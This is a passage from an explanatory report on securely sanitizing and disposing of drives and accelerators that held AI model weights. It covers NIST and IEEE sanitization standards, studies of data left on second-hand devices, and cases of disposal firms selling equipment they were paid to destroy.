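| Self-encryption, never locked | Only by destroying the drive, because the key is inside it |
| Self-encryption, locked, password stored elsewhere | Perhaps, by destroying the password, if the firmware ties the key to it |
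| Software encryption, key on a separate server | Yes, by destroying every copy of the key |

A self-encrypting drive that nobody locked is the most likely to mislead an operator, because reading its chips directly would yield only scrambled data. On Crucial's MX300, for example, the controller holds part of what protects an unlocked drive's key, so a thief would need to get the original controller working again. But a repair depot that fixed the controller could read everything on the drive.

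With software encryption, the operator can cryptographically erase a drive without touching it, even if it is already with a courier. The first three premises still have to be true, and the operator can check them from its own records. If the operator has no such key to destroy, SNIA notes that physical destruction may be the only way to prevent data recovery from a failed drive that ignores commands. The example site has only three or four failed drives a day, so it could reasonably destroy all of them, including those it believes it has erased.

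## What do the sanitization standards require?

Anyone disposing of a drive has to choose between erasing and destroying it. In the United States, NIST publishes a general guide to that choice, the engineering association IEEE publishes a technical standard, and the National Security Agency (NSA) sets rules for classified data. NIST's guide and the IEEE standard cover drives thoroughly but contain little guidance for AI developers on accelerators.

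### Clear, Purge and Destroy

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), which is Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88, replaced the 2014 version in September 2025. It defines sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort", so whether a drive passes depends on who might try to recover the data. An erasure that stops a buyer with recovery software may not stop an intelligence service with a laboratory.

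*NIST 800-88 Rev.2*, Connolly's article for the erasure-software company Blancco, quotes the guide's final text and describes its three methods. Clear replaces the data in every location a user can address, usually by overwriting it, and protects against someone who reads the drive through its normal interface. Purge makes recovery infeasible even with state-of-the-art laboratory techniques but can leave the drive usable. Destroy gives the same protection and makes the drive unusable. On a solid-state drive, ordinary overwriting achieves only Clear because it misses the hidden space.

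The choice depends mainly on how much harm disclosure would do and where the drive is going next.

| Sensitivity of the data | Drive stays in the organization | Drive leaves the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Purge if possible, otherwise Clear | Purge |
| Moderate | Purge | Purge |
| High | Purge | Destroy |

A developer that spent $100 million training a model would presumably rate its weights as high. NIST then advises destroying every drive that held them before it leaves the company, even if it still works and has already been purged. The example site, which retires about 25,000 drives a year, could move those drives to other servers but couldn't sell any that had held cached weights.

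It isn't always obvious when a drive has left the organization's control. Under Chandramouli and Hibbard's July 2025 draft of the guide, a part sent out for maintenance is still under the organization's control if the contract protects the confidentiality of its data. A part exchanged under warranty is not, because it won't come back. The same depot worker could handle both parts, and a confidentiality clause doesn't stop that worker from reading the drive, though it gives the developer grounds to sue.

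### What changed in 2025

The 2014 version of NIST SP 800-88 specified which technique administrators should use on each type of device. Revision 2 calls for an organization to set up a sanitization program with a written policy, named responsibilities, criteria for choosing a method, and records. For techniques, NIST now refers readers to IEEE 2883, NSA specifications, or any standard the organization has approved.

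This makes sense because storage technology changes faster than NIST revises its guides, but it makes a vendor's promise to wipe drives "to NIST 800-88" less informative than it used to be. The customer has to ask which technique the vendor uses and which standard describes it, especially since an "organizationally approved" standard could be one the vendor wrote itself.

Cryptographic erase is the exception, which the guide now covers more fully. According to a summary by BitRaser, which also sells erasure software, the encryption strength must be at least 128 bits, and the organization must sanitize any keys that encrypt other keys. The draft ruled out cryptographic erase if someone stored, or may have stored, sensitive data before turning on encryption.

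BitRaser reports that NIST's final guide warns that cryptographic erase may be unsuitable if anyone has backed up the keys or stored them outside the drive. This is awkward for AI developers because a separate key server is the only arrangement that protects a complete stolen server, and it also lets an operator erase a drive that no longer responds. NIST's concern is that a forgotten copy of the key could survive, though the final version clarifies when externally managed keys may be acceptable. A developer could give each drive its own key and keep a list of every backup, so that it can show that no copy is left.

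The draft also recommended getting a statement from the drive's maker on ten points, including how the drive generates its keys and which areas it leaves unencrypted. Its sample statement described an imaginary drive that keeps its device logs after a cryptographic erase. If that drive finds a defect where a key is stored, it tries to rewrite the location and can still report success. If a real drive behaved this way, its reports of success would be least reliable when it was failing, so a developer should ask its supplier about this point in particular.

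Encrypted data that remains on a device is only as safe as the cipher. Connolly notes that the final guide urges caution about data that will stay sensitive for a long time, because quantum computers might eventually break the encryption. SNIA's *Media Sanitization*, however, predicts that AES-256, the version of the cipher with 256-bit keys, will stay safe for decades. The risk is smaller for model weights than for medical records, because a model will probably be obsolete within a few years.

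A more immediate problem is how much data one key protects. In *The Storage Security Shake-Up*, Chandramouli, Suhler and Hibbard (2026) write that a 2025 revision of the encryption standard behind most self-encrypting drives recommends using one key for at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB) of data and sets a hard limit of 256 TiB. A 3.84 TB data drive with a single key would exceed the recommendation but not the limit. They expect that most self-encrypting drives may need changes.

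### IEEE 2883 and the trouble with shredders

The IEEE standard, 2883-2022, exists partly because earlier guidance was not strict enough. Suhler (2023), in *IEEE Security in Storage Working Group*, argues that claims of compliance are meaningless if a standard has no "shall" requirements, which IEEE 2883 includes. It uses the same three methods, though it calls the last one Destruct, and specifies techniques for each type of media and interface. For an NVMe drive, *NIST SP 800-88 Guidelines for Media Sanitization Explained* (2021, updated September 2026), from the software company Jetico, lists the Format command under Clear and the Sanitize command under Purge.

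Industry specifications for NVMe and for data-center solid-state drives now refer to IEEE 2883 for Purge, so a large buyer can reasonably demand compliance, but confirming it is harder. Suhler (2024), in *Storage Sanitization*, mentioned that the working group was only exploring a certification program. In January 2026, IEEE was still developing a separate standard on how to implement Purge and Destruct, and was revising 2883 to refer to it. The 2022 edition of 2883 remains in force, and IEEE (2025) has published a companion, 2883.1, to help organizations choose a method.

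IEEE 2883 accepts disintegrating, incinerating or melting a drive. It no longer accepts shredding or pulverizing because, as SNIA explains, a 2 mm square of a hard disk's platter can hold large amounts of recoverable data. The final NIST guide still lists both techniques but advises against them for anything above the lowest security category. An operator that shreds its drives on site to prevent theft would meet neither the IEEE standard nor NIST's advice if the drives held model weights.

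For classified data, the NSA's *Storage Device Sanitization and Destruction Manual* (2020) calls for disintegrating flash drives into pieces about 2 mm across. Jetico gives the same approximate size for disintegrating solid-state drives under IEEE 2883. A 2 mm piece is acceptable for a flash chip but not for a platter, possibly in part because a platter fragment still has its magnetic surface, which a microscope can examine, while breaking a flash chip also cuts the wiring that selects its cells.

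A 2 mm square fragment could still hold about 7.5 GB, or 0.75% of the 1 TB model in the earlier examples, because recent flash chips store roughly 15 gigabits per square millimeter. Reading it would be extremely difficult, and encryption would make the attempt pointless. Larger pieces are a much more practical danger. A flash chip's package is often less than 2 cm long, so a shredder built for hard disks could let one through whole, and someone could then read it with the kind of $1,000 equipment that Wei and colleagues built. A developer buying a shredding service for solid-state drives should first ask how large the pieces will be.

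### Who has to comply

NIST's guide applies to US federal agencies but not to their national security systems, and the NSA's rules cover classified media. Private companies can follow NIST's guide voluntarily. Jetico notes that IEEE 2883 isn't legally required either. An AI developer therefore doesn't have to follow any of the three unless a contract requires it. The SL5 draft leaves component disposal to existing baselines, so a developer following the draft would probably use NIST's guide.

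Government rules also define sensitive data in ways that may not suit a private company. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft cites an NSA policy under which unclassified media need no sanitization if they have never been in a classified system and hold no personal, Privacy Act or official-use-only information. Commercial model weights would normally fall outside all of those categories, so a company that copied its policy from a government template might forget to add weights to its list of sensitive data.

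Some vendors still advertise a much older standard, DoD 5220.22-M. This US Defense Department manual is the source of the "military-grade" three-pass wipe, which usually writes a fixed pattern, its opposite and then random data. The draft of NIST's guide advised against multi-pass overwriting because it adds very little protection, and the final version recommends Purge or Destroy when Clear isn't enough. Yet in April 2026 the disposal company Maxicom listed DoD 5220.22-M among the standards its certificates satisfy, along with IEEE 2883 and the superseded 2014 edition of NIST's guide. A customer can't tell from a certificate that names all three whether anyone sent the drive a Sanitize command.

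### Verification, validation and the certificate

NIST distinguishes between verification, which checks whether the technique finished properly, and validation, which decides whether the result is good enough for the data. Jetico gives the example of degaussing a solid-state drive. The operation can pass verification because the machine ran properly, but it fails validation because the data are still on the drive. Shredding can fail in a similar way if the pieces are larger than the organization allows.

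For Clear and most forms of Purge, verification now means checking the tool's completion status and any errors or signs that the drive is unhealthy. NIST no longer expects organizations to read back a sample of the drive unless their own policy requires it. Under SNIA's stricter approach, an organization that wants to verify a Purge reads the whole drive, or at least 5% of it in scattered places if it trusts the hardware.

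For weights, checking the full drive seems worth doing. Reading a 3.84 TB drive at 6 GB per second takes about 11 minutes, so one test server could check all 25,000 drives retired each year in around 12 hours a day. Checking a 5% sample of each drive would almost certainly find a leftover 125 GB shard but would miss a single stored password 95% of the time. Neither check reads the hidden space or proves that an encryption key is gone.

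The organization should then complete a certificate for each drive. According to BitRaser, the certificate records:

- the manufacturer, model and serial number
- the type of media and where it came from
- the method, the technique, and the tool with its version
- how someone verified the result
- who verified and validated it, with their position, contact details and signature, and the date and place.

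The method and technique are separate entries because "Purge" alone could mean a block erase or a cryptographic erase, and a customer may trust one more than the other. For a cryptographic erase, the guide also calls for records of the encryption settings, how the organization handled the keys, and any errors.

Even a truthful certificate covers only drives that completed the process. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft notes that records kept only at the place of sanitization can't show whether the organization is sanitizing all its media. It recommends also recording when a drive enters service and when it leaves the machine. An operator needs those records to spot a missing drive.

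### Three parts from one server

Suppose an operator removes a working data drive, an unresponsive data drive, and a failed accelerator from a server that held model weights.

| Part | NIST's guide | IEEE 2883 | What the operator still has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drive | Purge for reuse inside the company, Destroy if it leaves | Sanitize command for Purge | Whether to trust the drive's firmware |
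| Dead drive | Destroy | Disintegrate, incinerate or melt | Whether destroying an external key is enough |
| Failed accelerator | Memory counts as media, but without a specific procedure | No entry for accelerators in Jetico's list of techniques | Nearly everything |

*Storage Sanitization* (Suhler, 2023) describes a simple routine for a working drive. The operator stops applications from writing to the drive, sends the Sanitize command, confirms that it succeeded and tries again if it didn't, reads some or all of the drive to check the erasure, and documents the result. If the command or the check fails, the operator may destroy the drive. The paper also permits moving a drive to a dedicated workstation before sanitizing it, but this would mean carrying a drive with readable weights around the building, as SAP carried its four drives. The safer option is to run the first erase while the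 drive is still in the server.

If the server's software encrypted everything on the dead drive, destroying every copy of the external key could count as a Purge. NIST's table would still call for destroying a drive with highly sensitive data before it leaves, so the operator should do both. Destroying the key first protects the data while the drive is on its way to the furnace or disintegrator. A warranty exchange doesn't fit this advice, so the operator needs the option to keep failed drives.

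The accelerator is the hardest of the three. BitRaser's summary of the final guide lists volatile memory such as RAM among the media covered, but the draft told most organizations to concentrate on storage that keeps data without power. Neither indicates how long HBM must be without power to count as sanitized. If the accelerator still responds, overwriting all its memory would resemble Clear. If it doesn't, the obvious remedy is to cut the power, but that isn't a usual technique for any of the three sanitization methods. Destroy would certainly work, but it would cost perhaps $50,000 in hardware, and the data would probably be gone already.

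Related gaps exist elsewhere in the server. Suhler listed non-volatile memory modules as a possible later addition to IEEE 2883. Hatfield's *IEEE 2883 Standard* (2022) mentions guidance on composite devices such as printers and copiers, which contain several kinds of storage. An AI server is also a composite device, so an operator can reasonably apply the same principle and sanitize each data-bearing part separately.

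For accelerators, the developer can write its own procedure, since NIST accepts an organizationally approved standard. A sensible procedure would be to clear the memory if possible, leave the board unpowered for a set time, and record the serial number and the time. It would also require the maker's statement of volatility, to confirm that no chip on the board keeps user data once the power is off. According to the draft, vendors describe volatility in different ways, so the developer should read the statement closely before returning the first accelerator.

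### Destroy everything, or reuse it?

Destroying a drive removes the need to trust its firmware. A technician can inspect the remains, while a drive that falsely reports a successful erase looks exactly like one that was erased. Chandramouli and colleagues call destruction the most certain method, though expensive and wasteful. They also list what counts as "proof" of sanitization among the open questions, even though two of them wrote NIST's guide.

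Advocates of reuse argue that destroying drives is wasteful. Hatfield objects that widespread shredding of hard disks prevents people from reusing them, harvesting their components or recovering the rare-earth magnets. SNIA also cites the carbon emissions from manufacturing replacements, and argues that a properly verified Purge removes nearly all the risk. Much of this advocacy comes from companies that sell erasure software, so it deserves some skepticism. But drive makers also support reuse, even though they would sell more drives if customers destroyed the old ones.

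Destroying used drives instead of selling them costs an AI developer a modest amount. If new drives cost $1,000 and used ones sell for half that, a site that destroys 25,000 a year would give up $12.5 million. The same site might have about 100,000 accelerators at $50,000 each, which would cost $5 billion, or $1 billion a year over five years. Destroying the drives would add roughly 1% to that annual cost, or nearly 4% if a shortage tripled drive prices. The delays caused by a shortage could matter more than the higher prices, because an operator that has destroyed its old drives may have to wait for new ones before it can repair a server.

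Reuse inside the company avoids much of this cost and is consistent with NIST's advice even for highly sensitive data. It still carries some risk. Connolly cites a Blancco survey in which over 30% of enterprises had suffered a data leak in the previous year, and a third of those leaks came from redeployed equipment that still held data. But an improperly erased drive is far less dangerous in another guarded server than in the possession of an outsider.

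The best policy for drives that have held weights is probably to purge them between uses, keep them inside the company while they are useful, and then destroy them. Most accelerators and ordinary memory modules can be returned to their makers or resold once they are blank.

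## How much data is found on second-hand equipment?

To find out how people dispose of old drives in practice, researchers buy used equipment and look for data on it. In most of their samples, more than half of the working devices still held recoverable data. But the samples come mainly from online auctions, and nobody seems to have tested equipment from an AI data center.

### From hard disks to routers

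In 2003, MIT graduate students Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat published an early and influential study of data left on used hard disks. They bought 158 disks from eBay and other sellers for less than $1,000 in total. According to MIT News' *MIT researchers uncover mountains of private data on discarded computers*, 129 of the disks worked, but the previous owners had properly sanitized only 12. Another 28 showed little or no sign that anyone had tried to erase them. The students used undelete software and tools that read every block of a disk, and found more than 5,000 credit card numbers on one disk that had been formatted.

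Formatting failed to remove data because it overwrote very little of the disk. *Remembrance of Data Passed* (Garfinkel, 2004), a talk on an enlarged sample of 235 disks, showed that formatting a 10 GB disk wrote to only 0.11% of it. Garfinkel also traced some disks back to their owners. One owner, a major electronics manufacturer, had a policy of clearing its disks and had apparently used the format command to do it. Another disk came from a Chicago bank's cash machine and contained a year of transactions. The bank had hired a contractor to upgrade its machines, and the contractor had hired a subcontractor. The bank and the contractor both assumed that the disks would be wiped, but the contract didn't specify how.

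In 2005, a group of universities and the telecommunications company BT began testing used disks every year. *The 2008 Analysis of Information Remaining on Disks Offered for Sale* (Jones, Dardick and colleagues, 2009) describes the 2008 round, in which researchers examined 338 disks from auctions, computer fairs and eBay in five countries, using software similar to free recovery tools. The paper's country figures add up to 219 readable disks, of which the previous owners had wiped 61, or 28%, though the paper gives the share as 36%. On another 83 disks, somebody had deleted files, formatted the disk or reinstalled the operating system without removing the data.

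Studies of flash devices produced similar results. Diesburg, Feldhaus and colleagues (2015), in *Is Your Data Gone?*, found potentially sensitive data on 65% of 243 USB sticks. They bought about half of the sticks on eBay and Amazon and got the rest by trading new sticks for old ones with people at a US university. They also asked the university group how hard it would be to recover the data, and the answers had no significant relationship to the deletion method. Two thirds of those who answered "very hard" had used a method that left the data recoverable. An operator should therefore test its drives instead of relying on the confidence of whoever erased them.

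For *Survey of Data remaining on Second Hand Memory Cards in the UK*, Jones, Angelopoulou and Noriega bought 100 cards in 2018, mostly on eBay, and recovered data from 67. (The paper also gives a total of 65, which seems to omit two cards with deleted files.) Comparitech, a technology review site that paid for the memory cards, reports recoverable data on 54% of US and 63% of UK hard disks bought the same year. Researchers at Abertay University in Scotland later bought 100 used USB drives and solid-state drives, 98 of which looked empty. TechRadar's *Here's why you should never sell used USB drives or SSDs* reports that they recovered every file from 42 devices and partial files from 26.

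In 2023, the security company ESET bought 18 used business routers. SecurityWeek's *Enterprises Exposed to Hacker Attacks Due to Failure to Wipe Discarded Routers* reports that nine contained complete configurations and that the previous owners had properly wiped only five. ESET counts only 16 distinct devices, so it puts the share with complete configurations at 56%.

In the newest field study, *Poor Sanitization Practices and Questionable Digital Evidence*, Schneider, Fukami and colleagues (2025) recovered data left from earlier use on 76 of 1,211 cheap USB sticks (6%) sold as new, because manufacturers had built some of the sticks with recycled chips. They found no sign of recycled chips in 435 expensive sticks. An operator therefore can't assume that breaking up a drive for parts destroys its data.

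| Study, with year of purchase or report | Working devices | No attempt to erase | Failed attempt | Any old data | Wiped or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel and Shelat, 2000–2002 | 129 hard disks | 22% | 69% | 91% | 9% |
| Jones, Dardick and colleagues, 2008 | 219 hard disks | 34% | 38% | 72% | 28% |
| Diesburg and colleagues, 2014 | 243 USB sticks | Over 33% | Not stated | At least 65% | Not stated |
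| Jones, Angelopoulou and Noriega, 2018 | 96 memory cards | 38% | 32% | 70% | 30% |
| Abertay University, about 2020 | 100 USB and solid-state drives | 2% | 66% | 68% | 32% |
| ESET, 2023 | 16 routers | Not stated | Not stated | 56% | 31% |

Some of these shares come from subtracting one published count from another. For Abertay, the table assumes that nobody had tried to erase the two devices that didn't look empty.

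### Nobody tried, or somebody tried and failed

These two failures have different remedies, although headlines usually combine them. If nobody tried to erase a drive, it probably never went through a disposal process, perhaps because it was stolen or forgotten, or because its owner went out of business. Better inventories would help with that. If somebody tried and failed, the process existed but used the wrong tool, and testing a few drives would have revealed the problem. A large company with a written policy is probably more exposed to the second failure, as the electronics manufacturer was.

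Encrypted drives are hard to count because they look the same as drives overwritten with random data, as Diesburg and colleagues note. Only four of their sticks could have been encrypted. TechRadar's *Millions of deleted files recovered in hard drives purchased online* covers a data-recovery company's sample of 100 hard drives, one of which was encrypted. Digistor's *I Erased That Hard Drive. Didn't I?*, a test of 20 drives, groups encrypted drives with randomly wiped ones and single drives from RAID sets.

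The data drives in AI servers are usually self-encrypting. In studies like these, a locked drive would appear to hold no data. An unlocked drive would be readable, and the researcher would record that nobody had tried to erase it.

Most of the percentages also leave out dead devices. In the 2008 study, 119 of the 338 disks didn't work, and Jones, Dardick and colleagues warn that many of these probably still held all the data they had when they failed. If all of them did, the share of disks with data would rise from 72% to 82%.

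### Sellers, sponsors and definitions

A few sellers can determine a study's result. Garfinkel's larger sample had 176 working disks, 11 of which previous owners or dealers had completely overwritten with zeros. Eight of the 11 came from one eBay seller. Another dealer supplied 18 of the 22 disks that were blank apart from fresh formatting. The sample therefore provides much less independent evidence than 176 disks from separate sellers would. The 2008 researchers tried to avoid this problem by buying most of their disks singly or in small batches.

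Several sponsors of these studies have a commercial interest in the results. The disposal firm Sims Lifecycle Services helped pay for the 2008 disks, and Blancco, which sells erasure software, has run its own studies. ITPro's *Two-thirds of used disc drives on Craigslist and eBay contain sensitive data* reports that Blancco found personal information on about 67% of 200 drives in 2016. A 2019 Blancco study of 159 drives, covered by Recycling Today, found it on only 16%, although 42% contained data of some kind. Sellers are unlikely to have become four times as careful in three years, so the samples or the definitions probably differed. Commercial interest is a reason to distrust the exact figures, but it doesn't account for the basic finding, since the two MIT students got a worse result than Blancco did.

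How a study defines leftover data can greatly change its result. Of Garfinkel and Shelat's 129 working disks, 117 were not properly sanitized, but the Associated Press' *Even 'Sanitized' Hard Drives Can Hold Sensitive Information* (2003) reports that 69 had recoverable files and 49 had significant personal information. The same disks could therefore support a headline figure of 91%, 53% or 38%. *In The Wild Residual Data Research and Privacy* (Glisson, Storer and colleagues, 2016) compared six studies and found that they also differed in how they obtained devices and how fully they described their methods.

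None of these studies looked for model weights. A researcher who searches for names, faces and card numbers could easily overlook a fragment of a weights file, because it consists of numbers with no obvious meaning.

### What can a large operator infer?

*The 2008 Australian study of remnant data* (Valli and Woodward, 2012) is the study closest to data-center equipment. It covered 48 cases, mainly business-grade server disks and RAID sets from Australian auctions. Several of these cases also appear in the five-country study. Four disks from a mining company, bought for just over $60, contained its industrial control system and administrator passwords. Three disks from a firm that supported banks had been formatted but still held network diagrams and remote-access procedures. A pension board's server was advertised as unable to start, but the researchers got it running with other disks and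 recovered passwords from its original disks.

These cases show that readable server disks from large organizations can reach the open market, but not how often this happens. Valli and Woodward give no overall failure rate. They also report that many sellers advertised what kind of organization a disk came from, so someone looking for an AI developer's drives might be able to search for them.

An auction study measures the share of sold drives that contain data. An operator wants to know the share of its retired drives that get out with data on them, which could be far lower because the study's sample excludes drives that companies shred or reuse internally. Suppose the example site retires 25,000 drives in a year and destroys all but 100, which end up on eBay. If 60 of those contain readable data, a researcher who bought all 100 would report a 60% failure rate, but the operator's rate would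 be 0.24%.

Auction samples could also understate how often drives leave with data on them, because they exclude drives stolen for their data. Even a low rate may be too high, since eight of those 60 drives could hold a complete model if they came from one server.

Sampling equipment at the source would avoid much of this problem. Glisson and colleagues describe a study that examined 32 phones returned by employees of a Fortune 500 company and recovered more than 7,000 items. An AI operator could similarly test randomly chosen drives after erasure, before they leave the building. If it tested 300 and found no readable data, it could be about 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1%. At the example site, up to 250 drives a year could still leave with readable data. Showing a rate below 0.1% would require about 3,000 drives with no failures. Reading the drives normally would still miss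 data in the hidden space.

People who buy used drives may never recover the data left on them. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Korka and colleagues (2024), in *Security and Privacy with Second-Hand Storage Devices*, surveyed 46 people who had bought used storage devices in Switzerland. About 70% had formatted the device, nearly a third hadn't checked it for data, and none had used forensic tools. Most lost drives may therefore do no harm. But these were ordinary buyers, so the survey is weak evidence of what a competitor or an intelligence service looking for model weights would do.

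### Keys can matter more than files

The routers ESET examined contained few ordinary files, but they could have helped an attacker get into the networks they came from. Based on percentages in CXO Insight ME's *ESET Discovers Corporate Secrets and Data on Recycled Company Routers*, eight of the nine unwiped devices contained the keys that routers use to authenticate each other, and eight listed connection details for specific applications. Four had credentials for joining other organizations' networks as a trusted party. Only two contained customer data, so a study that looked just for personal information would have missed most of the danger.

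Help Net Security's *Researchers discover sensitive corporate data on decommissioned routers* explains that such keys and certificates would let an attacker impersonate a trusted partner and intercept traffic. This works only if the keys and certificates are still valid, which they sometimes are. Forensics Wiki's *Residual data on used equipment* describes a security consultant who bought a used device that had connected remote users to a British council's network. The device still had its full configuration, and the council hadn't deactivated it.

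In an AI data center, the equivalent parts are switches, network cards and management controllers. A disposal policy focused on model weights could miss these parts, even though a credential stored on one could give access to shared storage. ESET (2023) recommends wiping network devices before they leave the premises. The operator should also cancel any credentials stored on a part whenever it leaves, even if it has been wiped.

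### Accelerators and AI servers

No published study appears to have examined retired accelerators or complete AI servers. Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues review two decades of research on disks (including some from corporate servers), USB sticks, memory cards, phones, tablets and fitness trackers, but mention no AI hardware.

Cost is one likely reason. The memory cards in the 2018 study cost an average of £5.50, while a new server with eight accelerators costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The accelerators would also be the least interesting part to test, since their memory would be blank. Researchers could spend less by buying only the boot drives, network cards and management modules from retired GPU servers and searching them for passwords and keys.

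## Can disposal firms and their certificates be trusted?

A disposal firm that agrees to destroy a working drive could usually make more money by selling it. Most firms presumably keep their word, but courts have convicted both employees and owners of selling equipment they were supposed to destroy. The usual evidence that a drive was destroyed is a certificate that the firm writes itself.

### How a disposal firm makes money

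An ITAD vendor normally charges a fee for collecting, erasing or shredding equipment. If the equipment still works, the vendor may resell it and split the proceeds with the customer, or buy it outright and keep all the proceeds from resale. Outright purchase is common enough in Japan that the Japan Leasing Association's *情報記憶媒体を有するリース終了物件の処理等について* (2020) is about firms that buy computers from leasing companies when the leases end. Unsold equipment goes for scrap.

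If a vendor charges $10 to shred a drive that would sell for $500, secretly selling one drive brings in as much as shredding 50. At the example site, the vendor would earn $250,000 a year for destroying 25,000 drives worth $12.5 million. A vendor that shares resale proceeds is tempted instead to report a working drive as dead and keep the whole price. A vendor that has bought the equipment outright has no reason to lie about prices, but it loses money on every drive it shreds and every hour it spends on erasure.

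An employee can cheat without the firm's owners knowing. A warehouse worker who took home two of those drives a week could make about $52,000 a year, and the firm would still bill the customer for shredding them.

### The Kanagawa drives

The best-known theft of this kind happened in Japan in 2019. Kanagawa Prefecture leased servers from Fujitsu Lease. According to Monolith Law's *Trends in Personal Information Leaks and Loss Incidents in 2019*, the leasing company removed the hard disks that spring and hired a recycling company to dispose of them. The recycling company, Broadlink, had instructions to make the data unrecoverable (*Kanagawa government hard disks swiped, sold online* (2019), a news report reposted on a blog).

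A Broadlink employee instead sold 18 of the disks in online auctions over the summer. Hayashi's *ハードウェアからの情報漏えいリスクとその対処法* gives their size as 3 TB each, or 54 TB in total. The disks held unencrypted government documents, including tax notices with the names of people and companies.

The prefecture found out because a man who had bought nine of the disks contacted it. The other nine were still missing when officials announced the theft that December (The Japan Times, 2019). StorageNewsletter's *Kanagawa Prefectural Government Retrieves All Unencrypted Disk Drives Lost in Auction* says the prefecture eventually got all 18 back, though someone could have copied them first. A Tokyo court convicted the employee of theft in 2020 and gave him a suspended prison sentence.

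The prefecture had leased its equipment from a company that hired Broadlink, so the prefecture was not Broadlink's customer. An AI developer that rents its servers is in the same position.

The leasing association responded in February 2020 with a report, based partly on outside legal advice, that included proposals for government leases. In Japan, 97.6% of government bodies lease equipment. By 2021 the city of Yokohama, the prefecture's capital, had a rule that would have prevented the theft. Staff had to have the data erased before the equipment left the city's control, or else stay with the equipment from its removal until someone had erased the data or destroyed the equipment.

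Yokohama then broke its own rule in October 2021, when a contractor replaced two security cameras and a hard-disk recorder at an elementary school and took the old recorder away with the footage still on it. The following January, a person who had won the recorder in an online auction asked the education board about the footage (City of Yokohama, *市立学校の防犯カメラ等取替修繕工事における個人情報の漏洩について*, 2022). Perhaps nobody thought of a camera repair as data disposal.

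### Following a pallet

Even a certified vendor can keep a customer's drives intact for weeks. i-SIGMA, the industry's trade association, runs NAID AAA, a leading certification for firms that destroy data. Its *Certification Specifications Reference Manual* (2026) contains the rules, which make it possible to follow a pallet of 500 drives from the developer's loading dock.

The driver must hand over a receipt stating the type and quantity of material, which could be as brief as "500 drives". The driver may work for a subcontractor, in which case the vendor must name the subcontractor to the customer in writing and disclose whether it is certified. The subcontractor's workers must acknowledge that the material is confidential, but they are exempt from the employment-history checks and drug tests that the vendor's own staff must pass.

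The pallet may go first to a transfer station, a building without a shredder where workers sort and repackage loads. It can stay there for up to 15 business days. The destruction plant then has three business days to destroy the drives, or 15 if the job is unusually large, and the customer can agree to a longer period. Drives from a big clear-out could therefore sit intact for six weeks without anyone breaking the rules.

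The customer effectively cannot track the drives after the truck door closes. The vendor logs the serial numbers of the drives it destroys, so the customer could identify a drive that disappeared on the way only by checking its own removal log. The plant has to keep camera recordings for only 90 days. If the vendor's log arrived six weeks after a drive disappeared, the customer would have about seven weeks left to request the video.

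A Japanese case shows how subcontracting adds to the confusion. In July 2026 the leasing company NEC Capital Solutions told Tokushima Prefecture that two external hard drives holding about 460,000 records of personal information were missing. The work had gone to a subcontractor, Kawakami Kikai, without the prefecture's approval. A month later the prefecture announced that someone had probably destroyed the drives without erasing them first (MLex's *Japan's Tokushima says drives with 460,000 personal data records likely destroyed* (2026)). If so, the data are gone and no harm was done. But the prefecture couldn't be certain, because nobody could produce a reliable record of what had happened to the two drives.

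### What a certificate proves

A certificate of destruction records someone's statement that the listed drives were shredded, but it can't prove that they were. The person usually signs afterward, often for a whole batch, and may not have watched. The certificate is still useful because the customer can compare it with its own records and sue over it if it is false.

Some certificates are false. Intercon Solutions, a recycler near Chicago, promised to take apart and recycle customers' electronics and gave them certificates of destruction and recycling, but it stockpiled or dumped some of the equipment and sold intact devices to exporters. Resource Recycling (2019) reports that Intercon's customers included federal, state and local agencies, and that its owner was sentenced to three years in prison and had to pay $1.28 million in restitution. The Department of Justice's *Recycling Executive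 Sentenced to 3 Years in Prison* (2019) dates the scheme from 2005 to 2016, so customers could have been filing worthless certificates for more than a decade.

In another case, E-World Recyclers in California got a subcontract to destroy counterfeit goods seized by US customs officials. Its chief executive certified that the goods had been destroyed, but he sold them. A judge sentenced him to 21 months in 2017, nearly eight years after the company took the job (Department of Justice, 2017).

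Even an accurate certificate may guarantee less than the customer thinks. i-SIGMA requires vendors to record the serial numbers of solid-state drives only "where possible", and a customer can waive the requirement. It also sets no general particle size for these drives and requires only that they be too damaged to use. A drive with a cracked circuit board would arguably meet that standard even if every flash chip were still whole and readable. A developer's contract should require the vendor to record serial numbers and should specify a maximum particle size.

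Other kinds of evidence can catch more than a certificate does.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for a batch | A wrong total | Any theft that someone hides by adjusting the total |
| Certificate with serial numbers | Which drive is missing | A drive that a worker scans and then pockets |
| Video of the shredding | A worker pocketing or swapping a drive | Theft before the drives reach the camera |
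| Destruction on site with a witness | Theft up to the moment of shredding | A drive that never reached the shredding area, or pieces that are too big |

Someone has to watch the video of drives being destroyed, and it works best if the camera shows each serial number and then follows that drive into the machine without a cut. Otherwise the customer may not be able to tell which drives were destroyed, because they look alike.

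Witnessed destruction on site is much stronger because the drives don't pass through a truck, a transfer station or subcontractors. If feeding a shredder takes ten seconds a drive, shredding 25,000 drives a year would take about 70 hours, or less than two working weeks for each witness. The witness should work for the developer and check the drives against the removal log, since watching the shredding doesn't show whether any are missing.

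The main drawback is that shredding alone doesn't satisfy IEEE 2883, so a further step is needed. The developer can destroy the encryption keys, shred the drives on site under supervision, and send the pieces to a second plant to be disintegrated or melted. Because the drives are already in pieces, staff at that plant couldn't resell them as working drives.

Australia has rules close to this for its government's sensitive material. Vendors with the relevant endorsement must let agencies escort and watch the load. They must collect it on a dedicated trip, count the containers at loading, unloading and the shredder, and destroy everything the same day. The pieces must pass through a 9 mm mesh, and auditors check a sample with a sieve. Vendors must meet these rules on top of NAID AAA, which suggests that the Australian government didn't consider the ordinary certification enough. An AI developer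 could copy most of these rules into a contract, though it should ask for a finer mesh.

### NAID AAA, R2 and e-Stewards

The certifications that American disposal firms advertise most are NAID AAA, R2 and e-Stewards, and only NAID AAA is mainly about data. R2 covers responsible reuse and recycling, and belongs to the nonprofit Sustainable Electronics Recycling International (SERI). E-Stewards belongs to the Basel Action Network, a Seattle environmental group that campaigns against toxic waste exports.

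| | NAID AAA | R2 | e-Stewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who audits? | Independent security professionals | A certification body that the facility chooses | An accredited certification body, plus NAID AAA's auditors |
| Scheduled audits | Every two years | Regular audits, one per cycle possibly by video | Every year |
| Unannounced checks | Random audits | Spot inspections, some of them remote | Random inspections and GPS trackers |
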